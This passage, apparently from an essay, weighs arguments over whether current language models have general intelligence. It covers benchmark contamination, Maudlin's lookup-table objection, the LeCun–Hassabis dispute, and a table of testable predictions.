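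Another objection is that Chen and his colleagues shift their standard. They define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do, but respond to critics who point to tasks that require a body by calling this requirement biased towards humans. The philosopher Daniel Story notes on Daily Nous that their own definition is based on humans. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post replying to Chen and his colleagues, treats human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities", so its answer to their question is partly yes and partly no.

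Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that good test results do not establish general intelligence. They say the term originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that developers train models on the tests or on similar material. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) likewise argues that existing benchmarks do not cover everything general intelligence needs.

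Some of their evidence is dated. They say that models struggle with long tasks, but METR has since estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for one model on software tasks. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but that figure depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what AI can do. Their worry that models have practiced on similar tests is harder to dismiss, because developers rarely disclose their training data.

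Other critics reject the inference from behaviour to intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, points out that a big enough table of prepared answers could pass any written test without being intelligent. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table covering every 20-token question would need about 10^94 entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no real model works this way. Maudlin replies that the size is irrelevant, because the example shows that giving good answers is not, by definition, the same as being intelligent. That is correct, but it does not establish that language models lack intelligence. When a system far too small to store all its answers still answers well, that is at least some evidence that it is intelligent.

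Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind* that we already have a sufficient explanation of language models' behaviour, since we know that their developers trained them to predict tokens. He would accept that a machine has general intelligence only if its known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour. No machine could pass this test, because everything a machine does results from its mechanism. People would fail it too if neuroscientists ever fully explained the brain.

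### Which disagreements can evidence settle?

The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis is largely over whether to call people's ability to learn "general". Both accept that people can learn a great many things but not everything, and that a finite system has to specialise. They would probably give similar estimates of how long an accountant would take to learn to fly a plane. They also agree about current machines. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Hassabis considered these "nowhere near" human-level AGI.

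Whether human-level AI has arrived also depends partly on what the term means. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Musser asked several researchers about AGI. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term, said that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach said that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. Someone could agree with both and still call Astra generally intelligent, if they took general intelligence to require only competence across a wide range of tasks.

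Other disagreements lead to different predictions:

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Specialist systems will outperform general ones | One system matches the best specialist programs in many fields for the same total cost |
| Mastering language opens the way to almost every other ability | Language models keep improving at written work but stop improving at tasks such as spatial reasoning |
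| Models score well mainly because they have practised similar tests | They do equally well on new kinds of test that no developer could have prepared for |
| A single capacity underlies all intelligence | Improving one ability leaves unrelated abilities unchanged, even in very different learners |

The first claim needs careful wording. Many large models send each input to specialised groups of parameters, and Goldfeder and colleagues count this as specialisation. If every successful general system counts as a collection of specialists by definition, no result could prove them wrong. Comparing the cost and performance of whole systems avoids this problem.

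The second claim comes from Agüera y Arcas, who thinks that predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world that other abilities follow. LeCun expects this approach to fail because he thinks the physical world is too complicated to represent as tokens. Evidence from humans doesn't settle the disagreement, because language and reasoning are more separate in the brain than in a language model. Musser notes that some people with brain damage lose the ability to speak or understand words but can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music.

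If machines reach the same answers as people by thinking differently, they should make mistakes in different places, which can be tested. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The models' verdicts often matched people's, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models usually gave a confident answer. An editor who knows how often human fact-checkers make serious mistakes therefore can't assume the same rate for a model, even if it agrees with them on most sources.
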